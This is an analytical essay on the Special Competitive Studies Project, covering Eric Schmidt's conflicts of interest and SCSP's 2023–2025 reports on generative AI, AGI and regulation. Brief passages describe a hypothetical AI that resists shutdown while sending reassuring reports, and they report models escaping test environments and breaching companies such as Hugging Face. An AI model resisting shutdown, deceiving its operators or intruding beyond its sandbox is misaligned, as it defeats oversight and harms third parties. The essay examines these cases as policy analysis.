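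The law she cited forbids federal employees, including temporary advisers, from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Offenders can face up to five years in prison. Awarding a contract to one company is a particular matter, and a measure aimed at a single industry can be one too. Recommending a broad policy that affects a large and varied group usually is not. The commission's request for $32 billion a year in civilian AI research probably counts as broad, so someone who owned shares in dozens of AI companies could recommend it, benefit from it and still obey the law. Horvitz went further than the law required when he abstained from one part of the commission's work.

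Austin was also poorly placed to answer questions about the AI commission. It was not part of the Pentagon, as McFadden had noted in 2019, and by December 2022 it had been closed for 14 months. He was responsible for the other body covered by Warren's letter, the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that Schmidt had chaired earlier.

Schmidt's investments could have influenced the commission's advice whether or not he broke a rule. He had an obvious interest in more federal spending on AI, as did the four commissioners who worked for cloud-computing companies. But all 15 commissioners approved the report, including several with no comparable stake, and many people without AI investments also wanted the government to spend more. A disinterested panel could easily have made the same recommendation.

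Schmidt's Chinese investments complicate the accusation further. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that his private foundation made a $17 million investment linked to that industry in 2019, while he chaired the commission. It also drew on released emails showing that commission staff helped with his personal meetings in China. Quartz identified the investment as a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a private equity group with Chinese AI companies in its portfolio. The investment was embarrassing for someone warning Americans about China. But the commission's proposals to restrict technology exports could have reduced the value of such a holding, so it is poor evidence that he shaped the China policy for profit. The staff's help with his meetings is a more straightforward concern, because it suggests public employees spent time on private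 business.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argued that Schmidt played a major role in shaping the 2022 chip law and that his network of investments could benefit from it. Schmidt encouraged that view of his influence. According to Warren's letter, he said the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". But people often exaggerate their influence on a popular law, and this one had many other supporters.

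It is hard to predict Schmidt's views on safety from any of these holdings. In May 2021, while still chairing the commission, he invested in the first large funding round of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. As an investor, he could gain from rules that favoured careful developers or lose from rules that slowed all developers. To show that his investments had influenced the commission's position on safety, a critic would need more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed after he intervened.

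### SCSP's money and legal position

SCSP is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the couple's private foundation. Winters called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. That fairly describes its staff and subject, but its legal duties are very different from the commission's.

| | The commission | SCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Congress | Eric Schmidt |
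| Source of money | Defence budget | The Schmidts' foundation |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Had to answer them | Need not answer them |
| Meetings | Had to open them, under the 2020 ruling | May hold them in private |
| Leaders' conflicts of interest | Federal ethics laws applied | Federal ethics laws for officials do not apply |
| Lifespan | Fixed by Congress | No date fixed by law |

Tax law bars most financial deals between a private foundation and its main donors, and it penalises foundations that spend money on lobbying for particular bills. But it allows a donor to pay for policy research that would raise the value of the donor's other investments if the government acted on it.

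Private foundations must also file a public tax return each year, Form 990-PF, which covers their spending, investments and grants. The return is a limited guide to a project like SCSP, because a foundation can record a subsidiary's costs as its own spending rather than as a grant. SCSP listed 47 staff in 2023. On the rough assumption that each cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, the payroll would have been $9.4 million. Schmidt's foundation could therefore have been spending about as much each year on SCSP's staff as the $10 million Congress originally gave the whole commission.

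If the Schmidt family stopped paying for SCSP, it would have to find another funder or close, and Eric Schmidt is also its chair. Its staff therefore have a reason to avoid conclusions that would upset him, even if he never tells them to. But people also choose employers they already agree with, and Bajraktari had worked with Schmidt for more than two years before SCSP existed, so agreement between them is weak evidence of pressure. A report that criticised one of Schmidt's companies, or called for limits that would cost him money, would be better evidence of independence.

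The same family has also funded safety research. In February 2022 Schmidt Futures, the couple's philanthropic initiative, announced $125 million over five years for AI2050, a programme whose research topics include keeping AI safe and under human control. SCSP's donor set it up to work on competition, but his support for AI2050 shows that this focus wasn't due to an unwillingness to pay for safety work.

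Schmidt also had another route into government besides SCSP. Winters recounted a Politico report that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office. Such payments may buy goodwill and access even when nobody asks for a favour. Winters also criticised a blog post in which SCSP described protective AI regulation as a product of "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". The post is more direct evidence of SCSP's early views on regulation than anything in its financial accounts, though a single post does not establish a settled policy.

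Criticism of Schmidt continued after SCSP published its first major report, on competition with China, in September 2022. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report* notes that one of the center's government ethics scholars commented on the dispute. By then Schmidt was giving advice as a private citizen, so the conflict-of-interest rules for federal advisers no longer covered that advice.

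### SCSP in 2026

SCSP has kept much of its original leadership. In 2026 Bajraktari was still president and chief executive, with Gable as chief operating officer and Ponmakha as chief of staff. They were among the 13 former commission staff who remained at SCSP, out of 17 in 2023, and who made up a little under 30% of its staff of about 45. Work and Thornberry were still on the board of advisers. Schmidt was chair in June 2025, when Goldman (2025) described him as the central figure at SCSP's AI+ Expo in Washington. Technology executives and Army officers filled the convention centre, and there were panels on winning the "AI innovation race".

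The foundation was still SCSP's parent. Four people worked on government affairs at SCSP, and two of them had handled relations with Congress for the commission. One of those two, Jenilee Keefe Singer, had also been a senior AI policy adviser at NIST, the standards agency.

SCSP's list of current and former expert advisers includes people who disagree sharply about AI risk. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz has campaigned against heavy regulation of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI could arrive within a few years, that controlling it was an unsolved problem and that the United States had to build it before China. Because the advisers' views vary so much, the list is a poor guide to SCSP's own position. Staff job titles are a little more informative. None includes AI safety, although Elluru still directs work on AI governance and one colleague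 works on AI adoption.

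## How SCSP described generative AI in 2023

SCSP was a year old when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and eleven weeks earlier it had published a report setting out its agenda for competing with China. In September 2023 it published *Generative AI*. Part One analyses the technology, and Part Two consists of memos to the government. Comparing the two reports shows how much the arrival of capable general-purpose models changed SCSP's view of safety.

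### The position before ChatGPT

When SCSP (2022) announced its first report on 12 September 2022, it warned that the United States could lose the technology competition with China unless the country took dramatic action. In SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that the commission had left "much unfinished business" on other technologies that mattered to the rivalry, such as biotechnology and new sources of energy. SCSP described defeat as a world in which China controlled the digital infrastructure, used other countries' dependence as leverage and annexed Taiwan.

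The preface quotes Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on "the most important century of all time for humanity". Karnofsky used the phrase because he thought very advanced AI might arrive this century, and his essays discuss the danger that it would pursue its own goals. Schmidt and Bajraktari used the line to illustrate the promise of technology and did not mention the danger.

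SCSP covered AI's risks in a separate chapter, *An American Approach to AI Governance*, which recommended that existing regulators govern AI sector by sector and concentrate on uses that could do serious harm. The chapter covered privacy, facial recognition, bias, disinformation and ways to appeal automated decisions, but not AGI or alignment. SCSP wanted to avoid both a "singular focus on minimizing risk" and the habit of moving fast and breaking things. Like the commission, SCSP valued safeguards partly because public mistrust slows adoption, and it adapted the commission's phrase in calling for "justified public confidence".

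For a "ghost chapter" in *The Technologies That Will Drive Future American Competitiveness*, SCSP staff asked GPT-3, an Anthropic model and the open model BLOOM about the rivalry with China. They generated several answers to each question and printed the one they thought best. They also printed a failed prediction by the Anthropic model, which was trained on data from 2021 and had rated a Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 unlikely. SCSP warned that such models could be biased, out of date or wrong, and that people might misuse them. It said democracies could either shape and constrain the models or cede "this cornerstone of the international competition to a rival". Presented this way, constraints are part of winning, and the choice leaves out the possibility that they might slow a country down.

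### How SCSP made the 2023 report

In spring 2023 SCSP convened a task force on generative AI, chaired by Tom Mitchell and the former NSCAI commissioner Andrew Moore. Its job was to propose options for governments, companies and universities to address what generative AI meant "for national competitiveness". The task force met three times, whereas SCSP had held 26 panel meetings for its 2022 report.

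Some companies that build frontier models took part in the task force. They understood the technology better than almost anyone, but they would also be subject to any rules the task force proposed. SCSP credited the task force with the report's definition of generative AI and said that many of its other findings had informed the report, but mostly didn't identify them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which passages reflect the companies' views.

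The staff also used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to summarise research, suggest text and look for weaknesses in the report's arguments, and people reviewed the results. A year earlier, the staff had treated language models as a curiosity and printed a few of their answers.

### Leading AI and avoiding an arms race

SCSP condensed its position into two principles, two objectives and three moves. The first principle is that global leadership in generative AI should be a national security priority, and the second is that winning the competition over technology platforms is critical to prosperity. The first is nearly identical to the opening principle of the seven the commission set out in 2019. But the commission also included a principle that ethics and strategic necessity are compatible, which has no equivalent in SCSP's two.

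SCSP first raised safety in its two objectives. It wanted the United States and its allies to lead AI innovation and set the rules for it, and to work "to avoid a destabilizing AI arms race". SCSP feared that AI's military uses and low barriers to entry would put ever more powerful weapons within reach of many countries and groups. It called for dialogue, shared norms, and regulations with "enforceable consequences" for AI weapons. This language was stronger than the commission's in 2021, when it rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance. Part One does not explain how SCSP would have solved that problem.

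The three moves are supposed to achieve both objectives.

| Move | What it involves | Objective it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Set the conditions | More data, computing power, investment and training | Leading AI |
| Shape the terrain | Work with companies and other countries on rules | Leading AI, by setting the rules |
| Accelerate implementation | Use generative AI throughout the government | Leading AI |

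Common rules might also help restrain an arms race, but SCSP mentioned neither an arms race nor talks with China in any of the moves. It also did not say which objective should take priority if pursuing leadership made an arms race more likely.

SCSP wrote that the United States wanted to avoid an arms race with China, and complained in the same sentence that the US military was moving too slowly. It proposed "Offset-X", a plan to regain a military advantage through new technology. In another passage, SCSP asked for safeguards that would not stifle innovation or "allow strategic competitors to get ahead". It set no condition that the pursuit of leadership must not weaken those safeguards.

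That condition limits the time available for safety. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, the United States can adopt a safety measure and stay ahead only if the measure delays its next model by less than the American lead. SCSP thought Chinese models were "at least a few months behind". With a three-month lead, a two-month evaluation would meet the condition, but a six-month one would not, however serious the danger being tested for. The time available would also shrink as China caught up, even though more capable models may need longer tests.

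An agreement by both countries to slow down would remove this limit, so the second objective would be valuable to anyone who wanted more time for testing. SCSP did not make this connection. This may be too literal a reading of a single sentence, but that sentence is the closest Part One comes to ranking the two aims.

SCSP compared 2023 to the years before the First World War, when industrial growth, insecurity and clashing ideologies led to catastrophe. It also warned that an AI race could be destabilising if countries used "coercive measures" to develop and protect their advantages. Chinese officials would probably count the American chip controls of October 2022 among such measures. SCSP described those controls as a tool of economic statecraft and did not discuss whether they might intensify the race.

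### Innovation power

The report's subtitle is *The Future of Innovation Power*. SCSP defined innovation power as a nation's capacity to invent, adopt and adapt to new technologies, citing an essay by Schmidt. It described generative AI as a flywheel that builds up this capacity in four stages:

1. People combine generative AI with other technologies, such as biotechnology and advanced manufacturing.
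2. The results change how people work and show them what AI can do.
3. Governments and companies change their plans to take advantage of it.
4. Their new priorities lead to better chips, algorithms, data and talent, which improve the AI and start the cycle again.

SCSP expected the cycle to bring a more general form of AI closer, though it acknowledged that developers might run out of training data.

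This picture suggests that a country that delays will fall further behind. If two countries' capabilities are 150 and 100 on some scale and both grow by 50% in a year, they reach 225 and 150, and the gap widens from 50 to 75. But the example assumes that the follower can't copy the leader. SCSP expected most capabilities short of the frontier to spread quickly, and even frontier capabilities to spread over time through leaks or deliberate release. The commissioners had faced the same difficulty in 2021, when they described AI as a source of lasting power that was also cheap to obtain.

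SCSP's methods of analysis also centred on national power. It offered policymakers five levels at which to study a technology, from its components to its place in history, and none covers how the technology might fail. It compared the United States and China in seven areas: government bodies, regulation, investment, leading companies, computing, data and talent. The section on regulation mentions American companies' voluntary safety commitments, but SCSP did not compare the two countries' safety research or testing.

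### What SCSP meant by misalignment

SCSP sorted the threats from generative AI into three classes. The table sets them beside the kinds of safety that they involve.

| SCSP's class | SCSP's examples | Kind of safety involved |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical | China gains power through AI; an unrestrained race destabilises the world | Mainly competitiveness |
| Misuse | Fraud, disrupted markets, cyber attacks, harm by users who don't understand a tool's limits | Misuse, with some reliability |
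| Misalignment | Biased content, factual errors, responses that miss the context | Reliability |

SCSP defined misalignment as "discrepancies between the user's intentions and the content the AI model generates". A chatbot is misaligned in this sense if it invents a court case for a lawyer who wanted a real one. That failure matters, but the chatbot is a tool, and the lawyer can check the citation and stop using it.

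A check based on SCSP's definition could also miss a loss of control. The network-running system from the earlier example could block its operators' attempts to shut it down while sending them accurate, well-written status reports, and the check could find nothing wrong because the reports would match what the operators had asked for. The definition also does not depend on who the user is. If a terrorist asks for help with a pathogen and the model supplies it, the content matches the user's intentions, and only SCSP's separate class of misuse covers the danger.

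SCSP's definition of misalignment left a little room for more than factual errors and bias. SCSP included "activities with undesired consequences", but attributed these to a model's failure to understand its context. Elsewhere it referred to the "long-term risks of model misalignment" from open-source models, which makes little sense if misalignment means only factual errors and bias. Some people who worked on the report may have had the broader meaning in mind.

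The narrow usage was common in the industry. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers described training language models to follow instructions as aligning them with users' intent. But loss of control was no longer an obscure subject by the time SCSP published its report. In May 2023, after the commissioners had written theirs, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

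Later events have made the omission more serious. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had escaped from closed test environments and hacked into companies. In one case, OpenAI's models broke out of an evaluation and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An intrusion that nobody requested fits poorly in either SCSP's misuse class, which assumes a malicious or careless user, or its misalignment class, which is mostly about bad answers.

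### AGI and Einstein's letter

SCSP took AGI much more seriously in 2023 than the commission had in 2021, when it thought breakthroughs were decades off. SCSP wrote that AGI was coming into view and that "extremely powerful and strategic capabilities" could arrive within five years. SCSP cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that AGI was approaching.

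SCSP discussed the subject most fully under the heading "A Warning", where it compared the moment to August 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt. SCSP wrote that Einstein had recognised the power of the atom and that his letter led to the atomic bomb, nuclear energy and nuclear deterrence. It said the age of AI would likewise bring great potential and grave risks.

Einstein's letter is an odd comparison for a warning about AI. Einstein told Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and urged faster research because Germany might be working on one. That is closer to SCSP's first objective than to its second. The German project never came near a bomb, and Einstein later regretted signing the letter. SCSP could fairly answer that nobody knew in 1939 how far Germany would get, and that waiting to find out would have been reckless.

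In making the analogy, SCSP also did not mention what sets loss of control apart from earlier dangers. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but they don't form plans or resist the people who try to dismantle them. SCSP said AGI would raise questions about consciousness, morality and what it means to be human, but it did not describe how an AGI might go wrong. It urged readers in the executive summary to approach AI without "irrational fears" and not to let "a desire to eliminate every risk" paralyse them, but it did not say which fears it considered rational.

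### Disinformation and the 2024 elections

SCSP named disinformation as the most immediate threat, since generative AI could produce convincing fake text, audio and images shortly before the 2024 elections. It expected hostile actors to use these tools to make their campaigns more intense and sophisticated. It also expected open-source models to let less skilled groups join in, and warned that without countermeasures the result might be "severe challenges" to democratic institutions.

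In September 2024, US intelligence officials reported that Russia and Iran were using generative AI to try to influence American voters, but described it as an accelerant and not yet a revolutionary tool. The best-known American case involved no foreign government. In January 2024, a political consultant arranged automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged New Hampshire voters from taking part in the primary.

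The damage seems to have been smaller than SCSP feared. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms around that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low number, and fact-checkers can't count fakes they don't recognise. Still, the evidence suggests that propaganda became cheaper and more common, with no clear sign that it changed a national election result. SCSP had also hedged its forecast with "may" and made it depend on a lack of countermeasures, so almost any outcome would have fit it.

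### Cyber attacks and biology

SCSP expected generative AI to write malicious code and tutorials that would help beginners carry out cyber attacks and let skilled hackers work on a larger scale. It thought attacks might soon outpace human defenders and make automated defences necessary. Like other kinds of misuse, this is a reason to build better AI. The breach of Hugging Face complicates that argument because it came from a leading American developer's own models.

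SCSP warned that a hostile government or terrorist group might use AI to design biological agents for assassination or even ethnic cleansing. It also warned that if AI allowed many more laboratories to work with engineered organisms, some would have poor safety standards and might accidentally release a toxic substance or contagious virus.

The risk of a serious accident grows with the number of laboratories, even if each is careful. If every laboratory has a chance *q* of a serious accident in a year, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* laboratories is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an illustrative *q* of 0.1%, the chance is about 10% a year for 100 laboratories and 63% for 1,000. A country could lead the world in biotechnology and still be worse off, since a virus from a badly run foreign laboratory would cross its borders. SCSP's case for leadership is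 therefore weaker for biotechnology than for cyber attacks, and its case for international standards is stronger.

### Open-source models

SCSP expected open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to bring more people into research and keep universities involved as companies grew secretive. It acknowledged that users could apparently strip the safeguards from nearly any such model. It concluded that "the diffusion of open-source generative AI models is irreversible" and that the government should build society's resilience instead of "chasing unobtainable controls".

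The first half of that conclusion is sound for models that companies have already released, because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copies. But a developer can still decide not to release its next model, and a government can influence that decision. SCSP itself noted that training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which limits how many organisations can do it and suggests where controls might work.

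SCSP's judgement has held up better for a different reason. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that a growing number of American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make up the trained system. If Washington had stopped American companies from releasing their models, these users could still have downloaded Chinese ones. Effective limits would have needed China's agreement, so cooperation with Beijing again matters more than SCSP's three moves suggest.

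### The forecasts about China's models

SCSP only partly foresaw the rise of Chinese open models. In 2023 it judged China's best language models inferior to American ones and gave several reasons. Less than 2% of the internet was in Chinese, compared with nearly 60% in English. Censorship made companies wary of releasing models that might produce forbidden content. China also depended on American chips, and Nvidia supplied as much as 95% of its market for AI processors.

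SCSP thought China could overcome these obstacles. It recalled that many Western commentators had expected the internet to undermine the Communist Party's control, but that China had built a censored internet that flourished. It predicted that open-source software and cloud computing could help Chinese companies catch up, and that these companies would probably still depend on American hardware.

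| What SCSP expected in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China could catch up quickly | By January 2025 SCSP itself was citing a report that DeepSeek's V3 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Chinese developers would benefit from open-source models | They did, and they also became suppliers of open models to American companies |
| Censorship could slow development | It did not prevent Chinese companies from releasing competitive models |
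| China would still need American hardware | DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips |

SCSP was right to warn against complacency, as China narrowed the gap without overtaking the United States. It was less successful at identifying what would hold China back. Its argument about the shortage of Chinese text was weak from the start, since SCSP itself noted that Chinese companies were also building English-language models.

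SCSP's condition on regulation implied that only a lead of a few months gave the United States time for safety measures. If so, the country had less of that time by 2025. It could accept less testing, try to agree on limits with China, or try to extend its lead. SCSP chose to extend the lead in its next major statement on AGI.

### SCSP on AGI since 2024

SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), published that May with "Strategic Victory" in its subtitle, built on the 2022 agenda and kept the same mission. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of a Schmidt strategy document, quotes a prediction that other nations "will undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve" AGI. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its crash programme to acquire AGI. According to The Washington Times (2024), the commission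 wanted the secretary of defense to make the programme a national priority and companies to receive multiyear contracts.

Two months later SCSP made a similar proposal in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a six-page memo to the President on how to win the AGI competition with China. SCSP divided AGI into levels, using a scale by Google DeepMind researchers on which a "virtuoso" system outperforms 99% of skilled adults. It expected AI to reach the next level that year. It thought the United States led in models, chips and data centres but China was better organised, and noted that China generated about twice as much electricity.

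In the memo, SCSP proposes running several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project in parallel, so that the country would not depend on a single approach. One would build a large computing cluster for AGI on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge and the President's AI adviser overseeing the work. SCSP chose a military site partly because it would speed up permits and construction. A steering committee would have six months to start the programmes, and a national infrastructure bank would help pay for long-term projects.

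The proposals for defence included export controls, protection against spies and mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers. SCSP also wanted AGI to be covered by the agencies that try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Sixteen months earlier it had dismissed controls on open-source models as unobtainable. The two positions are compatible if controls can stop future systems from spreading but can't recall existing ones, though SCSP did not say so explicitly.

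SCSP asked the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had weaponised against the United States. These were systems that could launch cyber attacks, spread propaganda or help make biological weapons. A president might well want such options in an emergency. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a powerful general-purpose system is a weapon, and a Chinese government that feared an attack would have reason to hide its best systems and finish them sooner.

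The memo does not discuss loss of control. It mentions controllable AGI only once, in describing a Beijing research institute that SCSP said was dedicated to building "safe and controllable AGI systems". SCSP listed the institute as evidence of China's ambition and did not suggest an American equivalent. Stronger cybersecurity would make an AGI system harder to steal, but it would not give its owners a way to correct it.

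The memo also omits the aim of avoiding an arms race. It calls for international cooperation on AGI security and for shared norms "to mitigate global risks", but none of its three objectives concerns restraint, and its conclusion refers to securing "dominance for the next century". In 2023, SCSP had not said whether leadership or avoiding an arms race should take priority. When it wrote about AGI specifically, it included only leadership, of the two aims, in its objectives.

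A short memo has to leave things out, and SCSP may have thought that other parts of government would deal with control of AI. But an adviser could raise the subject with a national security audience without opposing competition. Mitre (2025), in Senate testimony for RAND titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, recommended that the government prepare plans for several AGI emergencies, including a loss of control and a surprise in which China pulled ahead. RAND's president at the time was Jason Matheny, a former NSCAI commissioner.

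SCSP has since widened its range of subjects. In late October 2026 it was promoting its own commissions on robotics and quantum technology, and the ten reports from 2025 and 2026 on its home page covered topics such as electric cars, fusion energy, espionage and public attitudes to AI. None of the titles mentions AGI or loss of control, though the reports may still discuss them. One of the ten, on open models, is subtitled "How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race", which presents the spread of AI as another race to be won. In 2023 SCSP had treated the spread of such models as a fact that society would have to cope with.

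## What SCSP asked the government to do in 2023

Between June and November 2023, SCSP published a paper on where to put an AI regulator, six policy memos as Part Two of its September report, and a method for choosing which uses of AI to regulate. In these documents, SCSP asked named agencies for particular actions, sometimes with sums and deadlines. The requests are better evidence of its priorities than the general analysis in Part One because they are more specific.

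### Options for an AI regulator

In June, SCSP's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) set out ways to organise a new federal authority. The authority would establish how the government decides which uses of AI are of high consequence, and would review individual AI tools that companies submit. It could do both directly or in support of existing regulators. SCSP considered three places for it.

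| Location | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A new independent agency | Keeps expertise in one place, sees across sectors and has no older duties to distract it | Costs most, takes longest to set up and may draw work away from regulators who know their sectors |
| An office in an existing body, such as the Department of Commerce | Cheaper and faster, and can use the host's legal powers | The host may bend the office to its own mission, and other agencies may not see it as neutral |
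| An office in the Executive Office of the President | Stands on neutral ground and leaves rule-making to sector regulators | Cannot regulate directly or make independent agencies follow its guidance |

The first two options would not cover the whole government either, because executive departments and independent agencies cannot compel each other.

SCSP also compared four ways to staff the authority. Permanent employees would build expertise and reduce conflicts of interest, but they would be expensive and might lose touch with the industry. Fellows on loan from companies and universities would bring current knowledge for less money, though some might later work for competitors of companies whose secrets they had seen. Outside contractors would cost even less, but might not have enough time for a difficult review. A federally funded research centre, which works mainly for the government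 without being part of it, would keep its experts longer but might not save money.

SCSP did not choose among these options, although it seems to have become slightly less favorable to a new agency. In a one-page draft from May, *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), SCSP said such an agency would be more agile in a fast-changing field. In June it dropped that argument and warned that sector regulators might rubber-stamp the agency's work.

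The review of individual tools is the closest thing to an approval system in these papers. But SCSP worried that companies might hold back their tools if reviewers had ties to competitors, which suggests that it expected submission to be at least partly voluntary. It also did not say what would happen to a tool that reviewers found dangerous.

### Five actions in order of urgency

In September 2023, SCSP returned to the subject in *Governance of Generative AI*, a memo to the President and Congress. SCSP wrote that American regulation "rightly moves slowly" while the technology moves fast, so officials should begin with the powers they already had. It ranked five actions by urgency.

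SCSP put elections first because more than a billion people around the world were due to vote in the 2024 cycle. It wanted NIST to bring companies together to agree on a voluntary code for AI-generated media in elections. It asked Congress to choose an agency to warn the public about such media, and to clarify the Federal Election Commission's power over deepfakes. It also wanted the government to require online platforms to support a technical standard that records whether AI made or altered an item, with a federal body to enforce the rule. That requirement would bind private companies, so SCSP did not object to mandates in principle.

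The second action was to help regulators identify the uses of AI that matter most. SCSP thought regulators could not oversee every model or tool and should not try. It asked the White House science and budget offices to give them a common method, flexible enough to suit each sector but consistent enough for companies to predict the result.

Third, SCSP wanted restrictions on digital platforms from "countries of concern", beginning with TikTok. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, was testing a chatbot called Tako inside the app in Southeast Asia and developing a language model code-named Grace. SCSP feared that people would tell such chatbots more about themselves, and that a foreign government could use the information to target voters. It wanted Congress to introduce a narrow restriction that autumn and enforce it from the start of 2024, while developing a broader policy for other platforms.

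SCSP ranked a central AI authority fourth and asked the government only to "consider" it "over time". Three months earlier it had published a full set of options for this authority, but it now ranked the idea below a restriction on a single app. The ranking is defensible as a measure of urgency, since the elections had a fixed date and a new agency would take years to build. But that long lead time also means officials who want an agency have to start early, and SCSP gave no date or event that should prompt them to begin.

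### A forum under the G20

The fifth action was to create a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20, the group of large economies. SCSP hoped to launch it at the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host. The forum would deal with criminals and terrorists who use generative AI, with serious harm to society such as discrimination, and with uses by one state that infringe another's sovereignty. That list does not include loss of control or an AI arms race, although avoiding an arms race was one of the same report's two objectives.

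SCSP thought a treaty unlikely. Members would instead agree on standards that each country's regulators could adopt, then review one another's performance, as the Financial Stability Board does for financial rules. Investors might avoid a country with poor reviews. SCSP wanted China to be a member, partly to make global rules consistent and partly to discourage it from starting a rival body. Including China partly fills the gap that Part One left on talks with China.

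Companies that had trained a large enough model would vote alongside states. The states together would have twice as many votes as the companies. Each state would get at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies it had.

Suppose the member states are the G20's 19 individual countries and ten companies qualify, of which six are American, three Chinese and one French. If each of the other 16 countries is counted as having one company, the states' weights add up to 26. The US government then has 6/26 of the states' two-thirds of the votes, or 15% of the total. If companies vote equally, the six American companies have 6/10 of the remaining third, or 20% of the total, so the US government would have fewer votes than the American companies it was supposed to oversee. SCSP saw a danger that companies would capture the forum, and it wanted governments to pay most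 of the costs and outside experts to advise.

### Testing, licensing and incident reports

In its governance memo, SCSP asked for a law requiring companies to provide information about commercial generative AI models and the data used to train them. It did not go as far as asking for licences for frontier models, mandatory tests before their release or a duty to report incidents. It mentioned independent auditing in a footnote, as one example of governance without regulation.

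On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. SCSP cited that hearing in a footnote, so it probably left licensing out of its recommendations on purpose.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily committed to test new models before release, with help from outside experts. The tests would cover biological and cyber risks and whether a model could copy itself. SCSP briefly described these commitments but did not propose making them binding. It suggested the White House meeting as a template for its own election code.

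President Biden went further in an executive order on 30 October. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it had performed in red-team tests, but they did not need permission to release it.

| Subject | Company commitments, July | SCSP's governance memo, September | Executive order, October |
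|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Tests by staff and outside experts before release | No request | Developers must report test results |
| Protecting models from theft | Promise of stronger security | No request | Developers must report their protections |
| Loss of control | Tests of whether models can copy themselves | No request | Covers models that could evade human control |
| Marking AI content | Promise to develop watermarks or similar tools | Platforms must support a common standard | Officials must write guidance |

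SCSP's proposed forum also had a computing threshold, which would decide who could vote. SCSP didn't set the number, but gave Falcon 40B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, as an example that might qualify. Falcon 40B has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion units of text, which took roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per unit. The threshold in Biden's order was about 400 times higher. SCSP was therefore willing to single out developers by the size of their models, including much smaller models than Biden's order targeted, to give them influence but not to give them duties.

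SCSP could have asked for a limited duty to report, like the one Biden imposed less than two months later, without deciding how every test should work. In its defence, the companies had made their promises only weeks earlier, and nobody had a settled way to test such models, so a detailed rule might soon have been out of date. But the standards for marking AI content were also immature, and SCSP wanted to make platforms support them.

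### Scoring a hospital triage tool

In November SCSP produced its own version of the method it had asked the White House to provide. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023), written with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is a template for regulators. Rama Elluru, who had helped write the commission's guide to responsible AI, explained the framework's purpose in SCSP's announcement: "We cannot, nor should we, regulate every AI use case."

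For example, a regulator reviewing a tool that ranks emergency department patients by how urgently they need a doctor would first ask whether it could plausibly have a significant effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. A wrong ranking might leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, so the regulator would go on to a full assessment.

In the second step, the regulator scores harms and benefits separately. The framework has ten categories of each, with specific examples, and the regulator can score every factor from 1 to 5. The table shows this for one harm and one benefit, with invented scores.

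| | Harm: misdiagnosis | Benefit: more patients get care |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or impact | Scale 5, scope 3, disproportionality 3, duration 4 | Scale 4, scope 4, duration 3, proportionality 3 |
| Total as a share of the maximum | 15/20 = 0.75 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Likelihood | Probability 3, frequency 2, difficulty of detection 4, difficulty of opting out 5 | Probability 4, frequency 4 |
| Total as a share of the maximum | 14/20 = 0.70 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
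| Magnitude (the two shares multiplied) | 0.525 | 0.56 |

In the third step, the regulator decides whether the use is highly consequential. With a threshold of 0.5, this tool would qualify both for its harms and for its benefits. SCSP let each regulator set the threshold and choose whether to fund, restrict or ban the tool.

The last step is to reassess the tool from time to time, for example if the hospital starts using it on children. SCSP recommended a public register of assessments, open to comment. The closest the framework comes to incident reporting is an open question about whether companies should have to report changes in a system's effects, much as manufacturers report defective products, or whether regulators should look for them.

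The method suits the triage tool well because it draws attention to facts that an accuracy test would miss, such as whether patients can refuse the tool and whether nurses would notice its mistakes. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that general benchmarks for fairness or toxicity are less meaningful for a particular use and cannot identify which risks are relevant to it.

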